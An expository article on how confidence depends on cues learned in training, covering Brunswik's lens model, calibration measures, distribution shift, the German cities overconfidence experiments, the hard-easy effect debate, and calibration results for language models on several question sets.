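# How model confidence depends on cues learned in training, and why it fails when those cues change

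## Cues, confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a judge assigns to an answer being correct. The judge may be a person who picks one of two cities as the larger and adds "70 percent sure", or a computer model that gives a probability with its output. Judges usually cannot observe the truth directly, so they rely on features they can observe, which psychologists call cues. A forecaster predicting tomorrow's weather may use today's temperature, and a physician estimating how many months a patient will live may use a slide of tissue. Some cues point to the right answer more often than others, and a judge with enough experience can learn how reliable each cue is and base its confidence on that. If a cue has been right eight times in ten, 80 percent confidence is reasonable the next time it appears.

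Confidence based on learned cues stays accurate only while the cues predict what they used to predict. When they stop, it becomes misleading, often without any noticeable sign. People answering quiz questions have this problem, and so do language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Psychologists and machine learning researchers often use different words for the same thing, so it helps to define the terms first.

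### The lens model

The scheme that connects cues to judgments comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception at Berkeley in the 1940s. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe one of his experiments in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* An experimenter interrupted a student at intervals during her ordinary day, on the street, at home or in the laboratory, and asked for the size of whatever she had been looking at. She might answer "three-and-a-half feet" for a second-floor window. She had to infer the size from the image on her retina and some hints about distance, any of which can mislead.

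Brunswik drew a judgment made from cues as a lens. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original image to his colleague Fritz Heider; Brunswik focused on measurement and experiment. In the diagram, lines fan out from the hidden state of the world, called the criterion, to a row of cues, then converge on the judgment. The cues overlap, so one can often stand in for another that is missing.

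The true validity of a cue is how well it indicates the criterion in a given environment (Brunswik's term was "ecological validity"). Its learned validity is how reliable the judge takes it to be. Cue utilization is how strongly the cue affects the judge's answer or confidence. A judge can know that a cue is weak and still let it sway the answer. Beginners in learning experiments tend to rely first on whichever cue stands out and only later on the one that predicts, according to Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*. Researchers can only infer a human judge's cue utilization from the judgments, but they can inspect a language model's internal states, which allowed Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, to add an internal stage to the lens model.

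Kenneth Hammond applied the scheme outside perception research in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median clinician's estimates correlated .47 with the scores. In this study, the true validity of an inkblot factor is its correlation with measured IQ, and its utilization is its correlation with a clinician's estimate. Neither correlation measures the learned validity, which is what the clinicians believed about inkblots.

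Brunswik measured a cue's validity as a correlation. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, measured it as a conditional probability, and their theory equates confidence with the validity of the cue that decides the answer. They note that a conditional probability, unlike a correlation, need not be symmetric, so a cue may predict the criterion better than the criterion predicts the cue. The two measures can differ widely. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, imagine someone who compares the populations of Australian cities and knows only which city is the national capital. The 20 largest cities form 190 pairs. Canberra is in 19 of these and is the larger city in 14, so the rule "choose the capital" has a validity of 14/19, or .74. Over all 190 pairs, with the cue scored as zero where neither city is the capital, its correlation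 with the right answer is only about .15, because the cue so rarely applies. The conditional probability is more convenient for studying confidence because it can be read directly as a confidence level. A well-informed judge who relies on the capital cue should be 74 percent confident.

Each number holds only for a particular reference class, the set of cases counted. The figure is .74 among the 20 largest Australian cities but would be zero among the six largest.

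### The lens model equation

How accurate can such a judge be? In 1964 several psychologists worked out an answer in terms of correlations. Take a series of cases, and fit two linear regressions with the same cues X_j as predictors, one for the criterion Y_e and one for the judgments Y_s:

Y_e = Σ β_e,j·X_j + ε_e

Y_s = Σ β_s,j·X_j + ε_s

The β's are the weights of the cues in the environment and in the judge's own practice, and the ε's are what the cues leave unexplained. Achievement, r_a, is the correlation between Y_e and Y_s. Each regression splits its variable into a part that follows the cues and a remainder uncorrelated with them, so the correlation splits into two parts as well:

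r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

R_e is the multiple correlation between the cues and the criterion. It measures the environment's predictability, as the accuracy that the best linear formula could reach. R_s is the multiple correlation between the cues and the judgments. It measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule, whether or not that rule is a good one. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, and it equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the environment does. C is the correlation between the two regressions' residuals. It rises above zero if, for example, the judge uses a cue that the researcher left out, or a curved relation that a straight line misses. When C is zero, accuracy is the product of matching, predictability and consistency, so a low value of any of the three keeps accuracy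 low.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics from 78 papers written over five decades, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Mean achievement was .55, with G at .81, R_e at .79, R_s at .80 and C at .05. (These averages come from the working paper; the article published the next year, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments.) Putting the averages into the equation gives .53 rather than .55, because multiplying averages does not generally give the average of the products. A judge with perfect matching and perfect consistency would have reached about .79, so people lost a good deal by using faulty weights and by applying their own weights unevenly. Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated that replacing each judge with a linear formula fitted to that judge's own answers would raise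 mean accuracy from .55 to .64.

The .55 probably overstates how well people do when they work without feedback. Most of the environments were learning tasks, where mean achievement was .60, compared with .44 in tasks that gave participants no series of trials to learn from. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) excluded studies with ongoing feedback or a chance to learn during the task, on the grounds that business managers and physicians seldom find out how their judgments turned out. Mean achievement across the remaining 31 studies was .39, or .45 after correction for measurement error and other artifacts of study design.

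### From accuracy to confidence

All of this concerns the accuracy of judgments, not confidence in them. A typical lens model analysis determines whether the weight of each cue in the judgment matches the cue's true relation to the thing judged (Brunswik Society, 2022). Replacing Y_s with confidence and computing r_a would not detect overconfidence, because overconfidence is an error in level and a correlation does not measure level. For example, r_a would not change if a clinician added 20 points to every IQ estimate.

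The scheme still applies, with one further step. An analyst scores each answer in a set as right (1) or wrong (0) and records the judge's confidence in it, then regresses both correctness and confidence on the cues and compares the two sets of weights. If a familiar name in the question raises the share of right answers by 10 percentage points but raises confidence by 30, the judge's confidence relies on familiarity three times as heavily as it should. The analyst also has to keep the intercepts, since a judge may weight every cue correctly and still be 15 points too confident throughout. The comparison is clearest when the effects of the cues add together. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues caution that when cues interact, the importance of a single cue may be impossible to isolate.

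Some cues affect confidence but are hardly related to correctness. In an example from the Brunswik Society, a resident estimates the average temperature across a US state at one moment but can observe only the temperature nearby. Nearby readings agree, which raises the resident's confidence. But this agreement reveals almost nothing about how much temperatures vary across the state, and the estimate remains unreliable.

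### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is well calibrated if the share of correct answers at each level of confidence equals that level. For example, 70 percent of the answers given with 70 percent confidence are right. People in quiz experiments are often poorly calibrated. Hertwig and Ortmann give typical figures of about 80 percent correct when participants say they are certain, and about 75 percent correct when they say they are 90 percent confident.

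Three measures are common in the literature. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy (the share of answers that are correct), and a negative value indicates underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is often measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of .50 means that confidence separates them no better than chance.

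The table shows three invented judges, each with ten answers, six of them right.

| Judge | Confidence and results | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten (6 right) | 60% | 0 | 0 | .50 |
| B | 90% on five (4 right), 50% on five (2 right) | 70% | 10 points | 10 points | .71 |
| C | 70% on five (2 right), 50% on five (4 right) | 60% | 0 | 30 points | .29 |

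Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Judge B is overconfident, but someone who rechecked only the answers at 50 percent confidence would find three of the four mistakes, and anyone who knew B's record could correct the calibration by subtracting ten points. Judge C is surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones, and its overconfidence is zero only because an error of 30 points upwards cancels one of 30 points downwards. ECE detects these two errors, but it depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten of C's answers were in a single group, ECE would also be zero.

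Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in three ways, which can give different results. The first uses the output probability. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter "B" can serve as confidence in answer B. This is harder with free text, because the probability of an answer is split among its many possible wordings. The second is to ask the model for a number, such as "85 percent". The model generates that number as text, so it may not correspond consistently to the output probabilities behind the answer. The third is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how often the most frequent answer appears. If nine out of ten answers match, the confidence is 90 percent.

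Agreement among repeated answers measures something close to consistency, and human data give some reason for caution about it. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, R_s, the fit of a person's judgments to a linear rule, correlated .52 with achievement but only .08 with R_e, the predictability of the environment. People applied their rules about as steadily in noisy environments as in predictable ones. The parallel is loose because R_s does not measure how often a judge repeats an answer, but a judge that gives the same answer ten times out of ten may only be following the same bad cue each time.

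### Three ways in which conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use, or "deployment". Different kinds of shift affect the model's confidence in quite different ways. For example, an office spam filter might use the word "invoice" as a cue.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the cue remains as valid as before. For example, the office may start to receive more messages containing "invoice", while the chance that such a message is spam stays the same. Confidence that was right for each kind of message therefore remains right.

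The frequency of the outcomes can also change, which is called label shift. Suppose a word occurs in 40 percent of spam and 10 percent of genuine mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message with the word is spam 80 percent of the time. If only a tenth of all mail is spam, that drops to 31 percent. A filter that still gives messages with the word 80 percent confidence of being spam is then far too confident, even though spammers and genuine senders write exactly as before.

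Finally, what the cue predicts may change, which is called concept shift. This happens when spammers stop using the word, or when a new supplier starts sending hundreds of real invoices. A cue is spurious if its relation to the right answer differs between environments in this way. During training, a spurious cue can look as good as any other cue, and it often looks better.

### Splitting overconfidence in two

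A judge can be overconfident in deployment for two reasons, which simple arithmetic can distinguish. Its confidence may never have matched how often its cues had been right, or it may have matched well until the cues became less reliable.

Sort the questions by cue pattern c, that is, by the combination of cues present and the answer that the judge gives. Let q(c) be the share of deployment questions with pattern c, confidence(c) the judge's mean confidence on them, and validity(c) the share of such answers that are right. Overconfidence in deployment is then the sum over all patterns of q(c)·[confidence(c) − validity in deployment(c)]. Subtract the validity that the same pattern had in training, add it back, and the sum falls into two terms:

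overconfidence = Σ q(c)·[confidence(c) − validity in training(c)] + Σ q(c)·[validity in training(c) − validity in deployment(c)]

The first sum is the tracking error, the failure of confidence to follow what there was to learn. The second is the shift effect. It would remain even for a judge who had learned the training record perfectly and reported it honestly. (As in the definition of overconfidence, a negative total means underconfidence.)

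Hertwig and Ortmann suppose that an experimenter asks only about Canberra paired with Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide, the five cities larger than the capital. A person who follows the capital cue with 75 percent confidence gets every pair wrong and is overconfident by 75 points. If the 20 largest cities stand in for past experience, the tracking error is .75 − .74, or one point. The other 74 points are shift effect, caused entirely by the experimenter's choice of questions.

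The example also shows that the kind of shift depends on how finely one describes the cases. If they are described by city name, only the mix has changed, because Sydney was always larger than Canberra and the experimenter now asks about it more often. But if they are described by the one cue this person has, the meaning of that cue has reversed. For confidence, the relevant description is the one based on cues the judge can use.

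A change in the mix of questions can produce overconfidence even when no cue's validity changes. Suppose that in training half the questions have a strong cue with validity .90, on which the judge is 80 percent confident, and half have a weak cue with validity .50, on which it is 60 percent confident. The two errors cancel, so the judge looks calibrated on average. If weak-cue questions make up 80 percent of deployment, the tracking error becomes .2·(−.10) + .8·(.10), or 6 points of overconfidence, with no shift effect. If the strong cue's validity also falls to .60, the shift effect adds .2·(.30), another 6 points. An evaluator who saw only the total of 12 points would not know whether to retrain the judge's confidence or look for a better cue.

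The split has limits. The two terms can have opposite signs and offset each other, so an underconfident judge in a deteriorating environment may look well calibrated. A pattern that never occurred in training has no training validity, so the split is undefined for it. The tracking error also doesn't distinguish a judge who learned the wrong validity from one who learned the right validity but expressed it badly. Distinguishing them requires a separate measure of what the judge learned.

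The nine cases below range from a 1991 experiment on German cities to language models of 2026. Each is interpreted using the split, though researchers can compute more of it in some cases than in others. For city populations, they can calculate a cue's validity by counting over the whole reference class. A language model's training text is vast and often secret, so the nearest substitute is usually the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions that resemble the training data. The estimate of the shift effect is then only as good as that resemblance.

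## German cities: confidence on random and on selected questions

By the end of the 1980s, most psychologists who studied confidence regarded overconfidence as a stable fact about people, since rewards, warnings and clearer instructions did little to reduce it. Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that it came from the choice of questions. Quiz writers like questions that are hard or have surprising answers. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because nearly everyone wrongly picks New York, but they wouldn't bother to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. As with the five Canberra pairs, such questions can make even a person who has learned her cues perfectly look overconfident. To test this explanation, the researchers needed a theory of where confidence comes from and a set of questions that nobody had hand-picked.

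### From a cue to a confidence level

Their theory covers quick answers to questions with two options, such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn?" A person first tries to answer from memory. This works if she remembers both populations, or at least two ranges that don't overlap (say, between 100,000 and 200,000 for Heidelberg and more than 290,000 for Bonn). She can also answer by elimination. For example, if she is asked whether a car with the letter P comes from Poland or Portugal and knows that Polish cars carry PL, she can conclude that it comes from Portugal. In all these cases she reports 100 percent confidence. Memory sometimes fails, so the theory allows for some overconfidence at the top of the scale.

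In an earlier study of people thinking aloud, they answered only about 19 percent of general-knowledge questions by direct recall. When recall fails, a person builds what Gigerenzer and colleagues call a probabilistic mental model. She treats the two cities as members of a larger reference class, perhaps all cities in Germany, and looks for features that go with size in that class. The choice of class determines which cues are available, so a cue based on German football can't help her compare Hyderabad and Islamabad.

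She then goes through the cues, starting with the one she believes to be most valid. She considers whether only one of the cities has a team in the Bundesliga, the league of the 18 best football clubs, and whether only one is a state capital. She also considers whether one is in the industrial Ruhr area and the other in rural Bavaria, whether one has a shorter licence plate code, as large cities usually do, and whether she has heard of only one of them. A cue is usable only if she knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Her answer for each city can be "yes", "no" or "don't know", which gives nine combinations, and only two of them make the cue usable. For Heidelberg and Bonn, none of these five cues is usable. She may eventually remember that Bonn was the capital of West Germany. That cue applies only to pairs that include Bonn, and it is not especially valid, because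 Bonn was small for a capital.

The search ends with the first usable cue. If cue C separates city a from city b in reference class R, she chooses a when

p(a | aCb; R) > p(b | aCb; R)

where aCb means, for example, that a has a Bundesliga team and b has none. Her confidence is the left-hand side, so she ignores whatever other cues might have added. If she finds no usable cue at all, she guesses and reports 50 percent.

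Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated the true validity of the football cue for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in the 1988/89 season. In 91 percent of the pairs where only one city had a Bundesliga team, that city was the larger one. Suppose a fan has learned this figure and answers 100 such pairs drawn at random. She is 91 percent confident each time and gets about 91 right. A quiz writer then keeps the nine pairs on which the cue fails and only nine of the others. The fan is still 91 percent confident but gets half of the 18 questions right, so she is overconfident by 41 points, all of which are due to the shift effect.

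The example assumes that the validity the fan learned equals the true one. Gigerenzer and colleagues assume this of people with repeated experience of a reference class, though only on average over a group, and they call the assumption bold. They cite memory research in which people registered with little effort how often things happened. The assumption can be tested, because people who had learned the wrong validities would be over- or underconfident even on questions drawn at random.

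### Random and selected questions in Konstanz

West Germany had 65 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which form 2,080 pairs. For Experiment 1, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 of the cities at random and used all 300 pairs among them. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered the questions about these pairs and 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first and whether the zipper dates from before or after 1920. After each answer, the students marked their confidence on a scale from 50 percent (a guess) to 100 percent. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 97 other students and a new random sample of 21 cities.

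| Questions | Right answers | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, 300 random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 1, 50 selected questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Experiment 2, 210 random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 points |
| Experiment 2, 50 selected questions | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 points |

In Experiment 1, accuracy was 19 percentage points lower on the selected questions than on the random city questions, but confidence was only 4 points lower. Half of the students had read a warning that most people overestimate their knowledge, but it had no effect on their confidence. Half could win 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. Offering the prize raised confidence by 3.6 points on average but did not change accuracy.

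The near-zero figure for the random cities is an average in which overconfidence and underconfidence largely cancel out. When students were certain about a city pair, they were right 90.8 percent of the time, and near the bottom of the scale they were right more often than they expected. They were still far better calibrated than on the selected questions, where only 72.4 percent of their "certain" answers were right.

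Each of the 25 cities appears in 24 of the 300 pairs, so a few unusual cities could have distorted the result. The new draw in Experiment 2 makes that less likely. The experiment also tested the objection that a scale starting at 50 percent forces confidence upwards. Half the students could use the whole range from 0 to 100, and they chose a number below 50 for only 1.1 percent of their answers. Their overconfidence was 3.7 points on the cities and 14.4 on the selected questions, compared with 1.8 and 16.4 for the students with the shorter scale.

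Some overconfidence remained under random sampling, since the 3.7 points are three times their standard error of 1.23. Of the 97 students, 60 were overconfident on the cities and 37 were underconfident, a much less lopsided split than the 92 and 5 on the selected questions.

### Estimating the total

After every 50 questions, the students in Experiment 1 also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the selected questions, these estimates were realistic even though the students were overconfident about single answers. Their confidence in single answers implied about 33 right answers out of 50, but they estimated about 25, and the true number was 26.

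Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this with a second reference class. Students think of German cities when asked about Solingen and Heidelberg, but of earlier tests when asked about their total number of correct answers. The paper compares the student to a wine expert whose friend likes to slip unusual bottles into a tasting. The expert may be fairly sure about each glass and still expect to get several wrong. Similarly, many students in Experiment 2 admitted that some of their "100 percent" answers must be wrong, but they had felt certain of each one and didn't know which to correct.

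If people expect tests to contain trick questions, they should underestimate their score on a test without any. This happened with the random city pairs, where 71 of the 80 students guessed too low, by an average of about 9 questions out of 50.

The combined figures are also much the same as they would be if students had simply expected to get half of any test right. The average estimates were about 25 right answers on the selected questions and 27 on the random ones, while the true numbers were 26 and 36. That explanation would still fit the idea that people judge totals from their experience of tests, but it would mean that the students did not sense how hard the selected questions were. Experiment 2 offers somewhat better evidence that they did. Among the students who estimated after every 50 questions, the estimates were 52 percent for the selected questions and 63.5 percent for the cities,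 and the true scores were 56.8 and 74.5 percent.

### Selected, or merely hard?

The two sets of questions differ in subject as well as in how they were chosen. To check whether the subject mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues took 50 city questions, each matched in difficulty to a general-knowledge question. The curve of confidence against accuracy for these city questions showed the same overconfidence as the curve for general knowledge, so the subject of cities evidently does not keep people calibrated.

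But the matched set doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation, since its questions were included because many students got them wrong. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky raised this objection in 1992. The students had scored 72 percent on the random questions and 53 percent on the selected ones, and psychologists had known since the 1970s that people are more overconfident on hard sets of questions than on easy ones. This hard-easy effect, which also appears in language models, might explain the whole difference in overconfidence, regardless of how the questions were sampled.

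The objection is hard to assess because a question can be hard in two ways. A student may have no usable cue, in which case she guesses, says 50 percent, and is right half the time, so she is not overconfident. Or her best cue may point to the wrong city, in which case she is confident and wrong. Both kinds of question lower the score. If most students rely on football and the larger city of a pair has no team, very few will get that pair right, and a researcher looking for hard questions will pick it. The matched set probably contained many such pairs, so we would expect overconfidence whether the cause was misleading questions or difficulty.

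A better test would use a subject that is hard throughout and draw the questions at random. Ronis and Yates came close to this in 1987, when they asked participants to answer general-knowledge questions and predict the results of upcoming basketball games. The games were harder to get right, yet overconfidence was larger on the general-knowledge questions, the reverse of the hard-easy effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues point out that the games could not have been selected for their surprising results, because those results were not yet known.

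### Rival explanations

Griffin and Tversky instead attributed errors in confidence to the person making the judgment. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, distinguishes the strength of evidence from its weight. In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is how warm the letter is and weight is how credible its writer is. People attend too much to strength and too little to weight, so they are overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when moderate evidence has a lot of weight.

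Suppose a coin lands on one side 60 percent of the time, and both sides are equally likely to be the favoured one. The odds that it favours heads are 0.6/0.4 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is 3 both for 4 heads in 5 spins and for 10 heads in 17, so in both cases the odds are about 3.4 to 1, or 77 percent. But 4 out of 5 looks more impressive than 10 out of 17. In Tversky's experiments with such problems, people overestimated the probability when the proportion was high and the sample small, and underestimated it when the proportion was moderate and the sample large. The same pattern appeared when people predicted choices in a series of games in which two players can cooperate or compete. They were overconfident about the choices of a person they had met briefly and slightly underconfident about their own.

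Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, the final report of the same project, extends this to quiz questions. People base their confidence on the balance of arguments for and against an answer and give too little weight to how reliable those arguments are. In a difficult subject the arguments are less reliable, but the balance can look just as one-sided. This would be a tracking error, and choosing the questions at random should not remove it.

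Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996) attribute the hard-easy effect to the way people translate a feeling into a number. On their account, a person senses how strongly the evidence favours an answer and says "90 percent" whenever that feeling passes a certain cutoff. On easy questions, answers that pass the cutoff may be right nine times in ten. On harder questions they are right less often, so the person would have to raise the cutoff to stay calibrated, and people do not raise it enough. In this report's terms, the feeling is a cue whose validity falls as questions become harder. The account therefore implies a shift effect on any hard set, whether or not anyone selected the questions.

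The third explanation requires no bias in judgment. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error in reporting confidence can produce apparent overconfidence. Suppose a student's private confidence is accurate, but the numbers she writes down vary slightly at random. She will write "100 percent" for some answers she was really 85 percent sure of, so fewer than 100 percent of the answers she marks that way will be right. More than half of her "50 percent" answers will be right, because 50 percent is the bottom of the scale and errors can only have lowered her number to it. The random city questions in Konstanz showed this pattern at both ends of the scale.

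A direct test gave little support to an even older explanation, that people choose an answer and then look for reasons to support it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked participants to write down a reason against their chosen answer before they stated their confidence. If people normally overlook such reasons, this should have greatly reduced overconfidence. It fell by only 2 points, and by 1 point in a group that wrote one reason for and one against. Gigerenzer and colleagues expected almost no change, because in their theory the next usable cue is about as likely to support the first one as to contradict it.

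### A review of 130 samples

The early experiments were too few to decide between these accounts, but by 1998 there were enough studies to compare whole distributions of results. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) collected results on two-option general-knowledge questions with a 50-to-100 confidence scale. They found 95 independent samples with selected questions and 35 with questions drawn at random from a defined class.

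Mean confidence was 73 percent on both selected and random questions. Accuracy was 64 percent on the selected questions and 72 percent on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively (95 percent confidence interval ±2 for both). The average absolute error was 10 points on selected questions and 3 on random ones, so the small overconfidence on random questions does not come from large errors cancelling between studies.

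To address Griffin and Tversky's objection, Juslin and colleagues matched the random samples in which people scored below 70 percent with selected samples of the same accuracy. This left 12 random and 29 selected samples, with an average accuracy of 65 percent in both groups. Overconfidence was 5 points on the random questions and 10 on the selected ones, again with intervals of ±2, and difficulty cannot explain this gap because it was equal in both groups.

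Confidence, calculated by adding overconfidence to accuracy, was about 70 percent on the hard random questions and 75 percent on the equally hard selected ones. This is roughly what the theory of probabilistic mental models implies. In a subject with few good cues, people can tell that they are often guessing, so they become less confident. They can't tell when a good cue happens to fail on a particular question, so their confidence doesn't drop.

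The review has three weaknesses. It counted a study's questions as selected unless the study explicitly described random sampling, so some "selected" sets may have been close to random, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. On the other hand, 17 of the 35 random samples came from the reviewers' own laboratory at Uppsala, which had helped to develop the sampling explanation. The review also compared studies that differed in many other ways.

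Juslin and colleagues also asked how much of the hard-easy effect is real. In the 17 Uppsala samples, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy. Two artifacts contribute to such a slope. The first is the random error in reported confidence described above. The second is that an unlucky choice of questions both lowers measured accuracy and raises measured overconfidence. To remove this second artifact, they measured accuracy on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other. With both corrections, overconfidence rose by only 2 points per 10-point drop in accuracy.

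That remaining slope is not reliably different from zero, but its confidence interval (±2.7 points) also includes slopes of more than 4 points. "Nearly eliminated" therefore fairly describes the best estimate but is too strong given that range. Their evidence from easy questions is stronger. A general bias towards overconfidence should appear on easy questions too, but they found no study with randomly drawn questions and accuracy above 75 percent that showed significant overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky's counterexamples came from difficult comparisons between US states, where people scored 51 percent on voting rates and 49 percent on levels of education. The confidence scale starts at 50 percent, so at those scores almost any error in confidence will be overconfidence.

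### Why almost everyone shows the hard-easy effect

The second artifact turns out to be very general. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, starts from the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence over a series of tests. Let d be the share of right answers on a test and f the mean confidence. Then

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

and this is negative, which means that there is a hard-easy effect, exactly when sd(f)·corr(d, f) < sd(d). It is enough that confidence varies less from test to test than scores do. A bored student who fills in confidence levels at random meets the condition.

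A judge whose confidence on each question equals her chance of being right will also look overconfident on tests that seem hard. Her score d on a test is her mean confidence f plus luck ε, so her measured overconfidence, f − d, is −ε. Bad luck lowers her score, which makes the test look hard and makes her look overconfident. On a test of 50 questions with a 75 percent chance on each, luck alone gives her score a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

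Merkle then added random error with variance σ² to the judge's reported confidence. The hard-easy effect is still guaranteed as long as σ² is smaller than the average of t(1 − t), where t is her true chance of being right on each question. If those chances are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, the average of t(1 − t) is .167. Estimates of σ² from real experiments are much lower, between .015 and .03. Practically every study should therefore find the effect, so finding it does not favour strength and weight, fixed cutoffs or any other account. Merkle also considers isolated reversals, such as the basketball result, weak evidence against the general trend, because two tests are too few to estimate a covariance.

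This undermines the argument from difficulty, but it doesn't establish the argument from sampling. Merkle's result concerns the direction of a slope. The perfect judge's good and bad luck average out over many tests, so luck could not have produced mean overconfidence of 9 points in 95 samples. Something else must explain that mean, and the selection of questions is the best candidate in these data.

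### Could anyone learn the validities?

Even if the sampling explanation is right, people may not arrive at their confidence the way the theory describes. Dougherty, Franco-Watkins and Thomas (2008), in *Psychological Plausibility of the Theory of Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that many of its assumptions conflict with the evidence on memory. According to *2008 Psych Review* (2009), a blog summary of the dispute, they doubt that people keep the necessary counts. To know the validity of the football cue, a person would have to register cities without teams as well as cities with them, but people notice a feature's presence more readily than its absence. The order in which cues come to mind may also depend on things other than their validity, such as how recently someone has thought of them.

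Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein (2008) reply in *Fast and frugal heuristics are plausible models of cognition* that people can acquire the order of cues from others, from their own experience or through evolution, and that none of these requires an automatic counter. They add that the argument about missing information would rule out most theories of cue learning. The 1991 paper partly supports them because, although it cites evidence for automatic counting, it explicitly leaves the mechanism open.

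The reply is more convincing for choices than for confidence. To choose between two cities, a person only needs to know that football is a better cue than licence plates, and a friend can tell them that. To be 91 percent confident, they need to know roughly how often the cue is right, which a ranking of cues does not tell them. Juslin and colleagues also say that their review does not validate the specific mechanisms, including automatic counting. Average confidence on random questions came close to average accuracy in the experiments, but this does not show that each student had stored a validity for each cue. The errors at both ends of the scale suggest that the students did not report exactly what they had stored.

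### How much of the overconfidence is sampling

On two-option questions about familiar subjects, the selection of questions accounts for somewhere between half and nearly all of the usual overconfidence. The higher estimate comes from the raw comparison, in which people were overconfident by 9 points on selected questions and 1 point on random ones. The lower estimate comes from the samples of equal difficulty, where the figures were 10 and 5 points. It probably understates the role of selection, because it compares misleading questions from an easier subject with ordinary questions from a harder one. If the questions from the easier subject had been drawn at random, people would have scored higher and would presumably have been overconfident by less than 5 points.

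The 5 points left over on hard random questions need another explanation. Juslin and colleagues estimated that random error in reporting would by itself produce about 2 points at 65 percent accuracy. Some of the rest may come from bad luck in which questions were drawn, since the matching deliberately picked samples with low scores. Some could also come from a real failure to allow for weak evidence, as Griffin and Tversky describe. With only 12 samples, the data cannot separate these explanations.

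These results all come from questions with two possible answers. People are much more overconfident when they have to give a range that should contain the true value, for example a range they are 90 percent certain contains the population of Bonn. Juslin and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the way random error interacts with the format, and a modest part to a tendency to stay too close to a first guess. They also set aside the many studies in which people overrate their own abilities or their chances of a happy life. People may have motives for overconfidence in those studies that they don't have when answering a question about Solingen and Heidelberg.

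## Language models on easy, hard and selected questions

Researchers disputed whether people seem overconfident because they misjudge hard questions or because they are asked too many misleading ones. The same problem arises with language models, because researchers often measure their confidence on questions that earlier models failed. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models six sets of questions, drawn mainly from existing trivia and exams, and asked for a probability with each answer. Mean confidence was 88 percent and accuracy 79 percent, so the models were overconfident by 9 points.

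The sets differ widely, as these averages over the eleven models show:

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions with four options) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension from a college entrance exam) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10.4 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam) | 58.6% | 84.0% | 25.4 points |
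| LifeEval (guesses about age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | 7.2 points |
| HaluEval (checking answers supplied by the researchers) | 52.1% | 68.9% | 16.8 points |

These rows average about 81 percent confidence and 72 percent accuracy when weighted by the number of questions. Both averages are lower than the headline figures, but the gap between them is again 9 points. The HaluEval row doesn't measure difficulty, because the models only rated answers that the researchers supplied, and 52 percent of those answers were true.

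Among the other sets, the models were underconfident on the two easiest and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. Four models solved about 96 percent of the puzzles and stated 94 percent confidence on average, while the other seven solved 37 percent and stated 78 percent. Nobody had chosen these puzzles because language models failed them, so that kind of selection cannot explain the 41-point gap between the seven models' confidence and their accuracy. The sample is small because Michael and colleagues dropped every question on which any model gave an unusable response, which left only 86 of the 230 puzzles.

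### LifeEval

Exam questions differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a task that keeps the question the same and varies only its difficulty. The prompt gives an American's sex and an age they have reached, and the model guesses their age at death. The model also estimates how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A sensible guess for an 80-year-old man will almost certainly be within 20 years, while a guess for a newborn will rarely be within one year.

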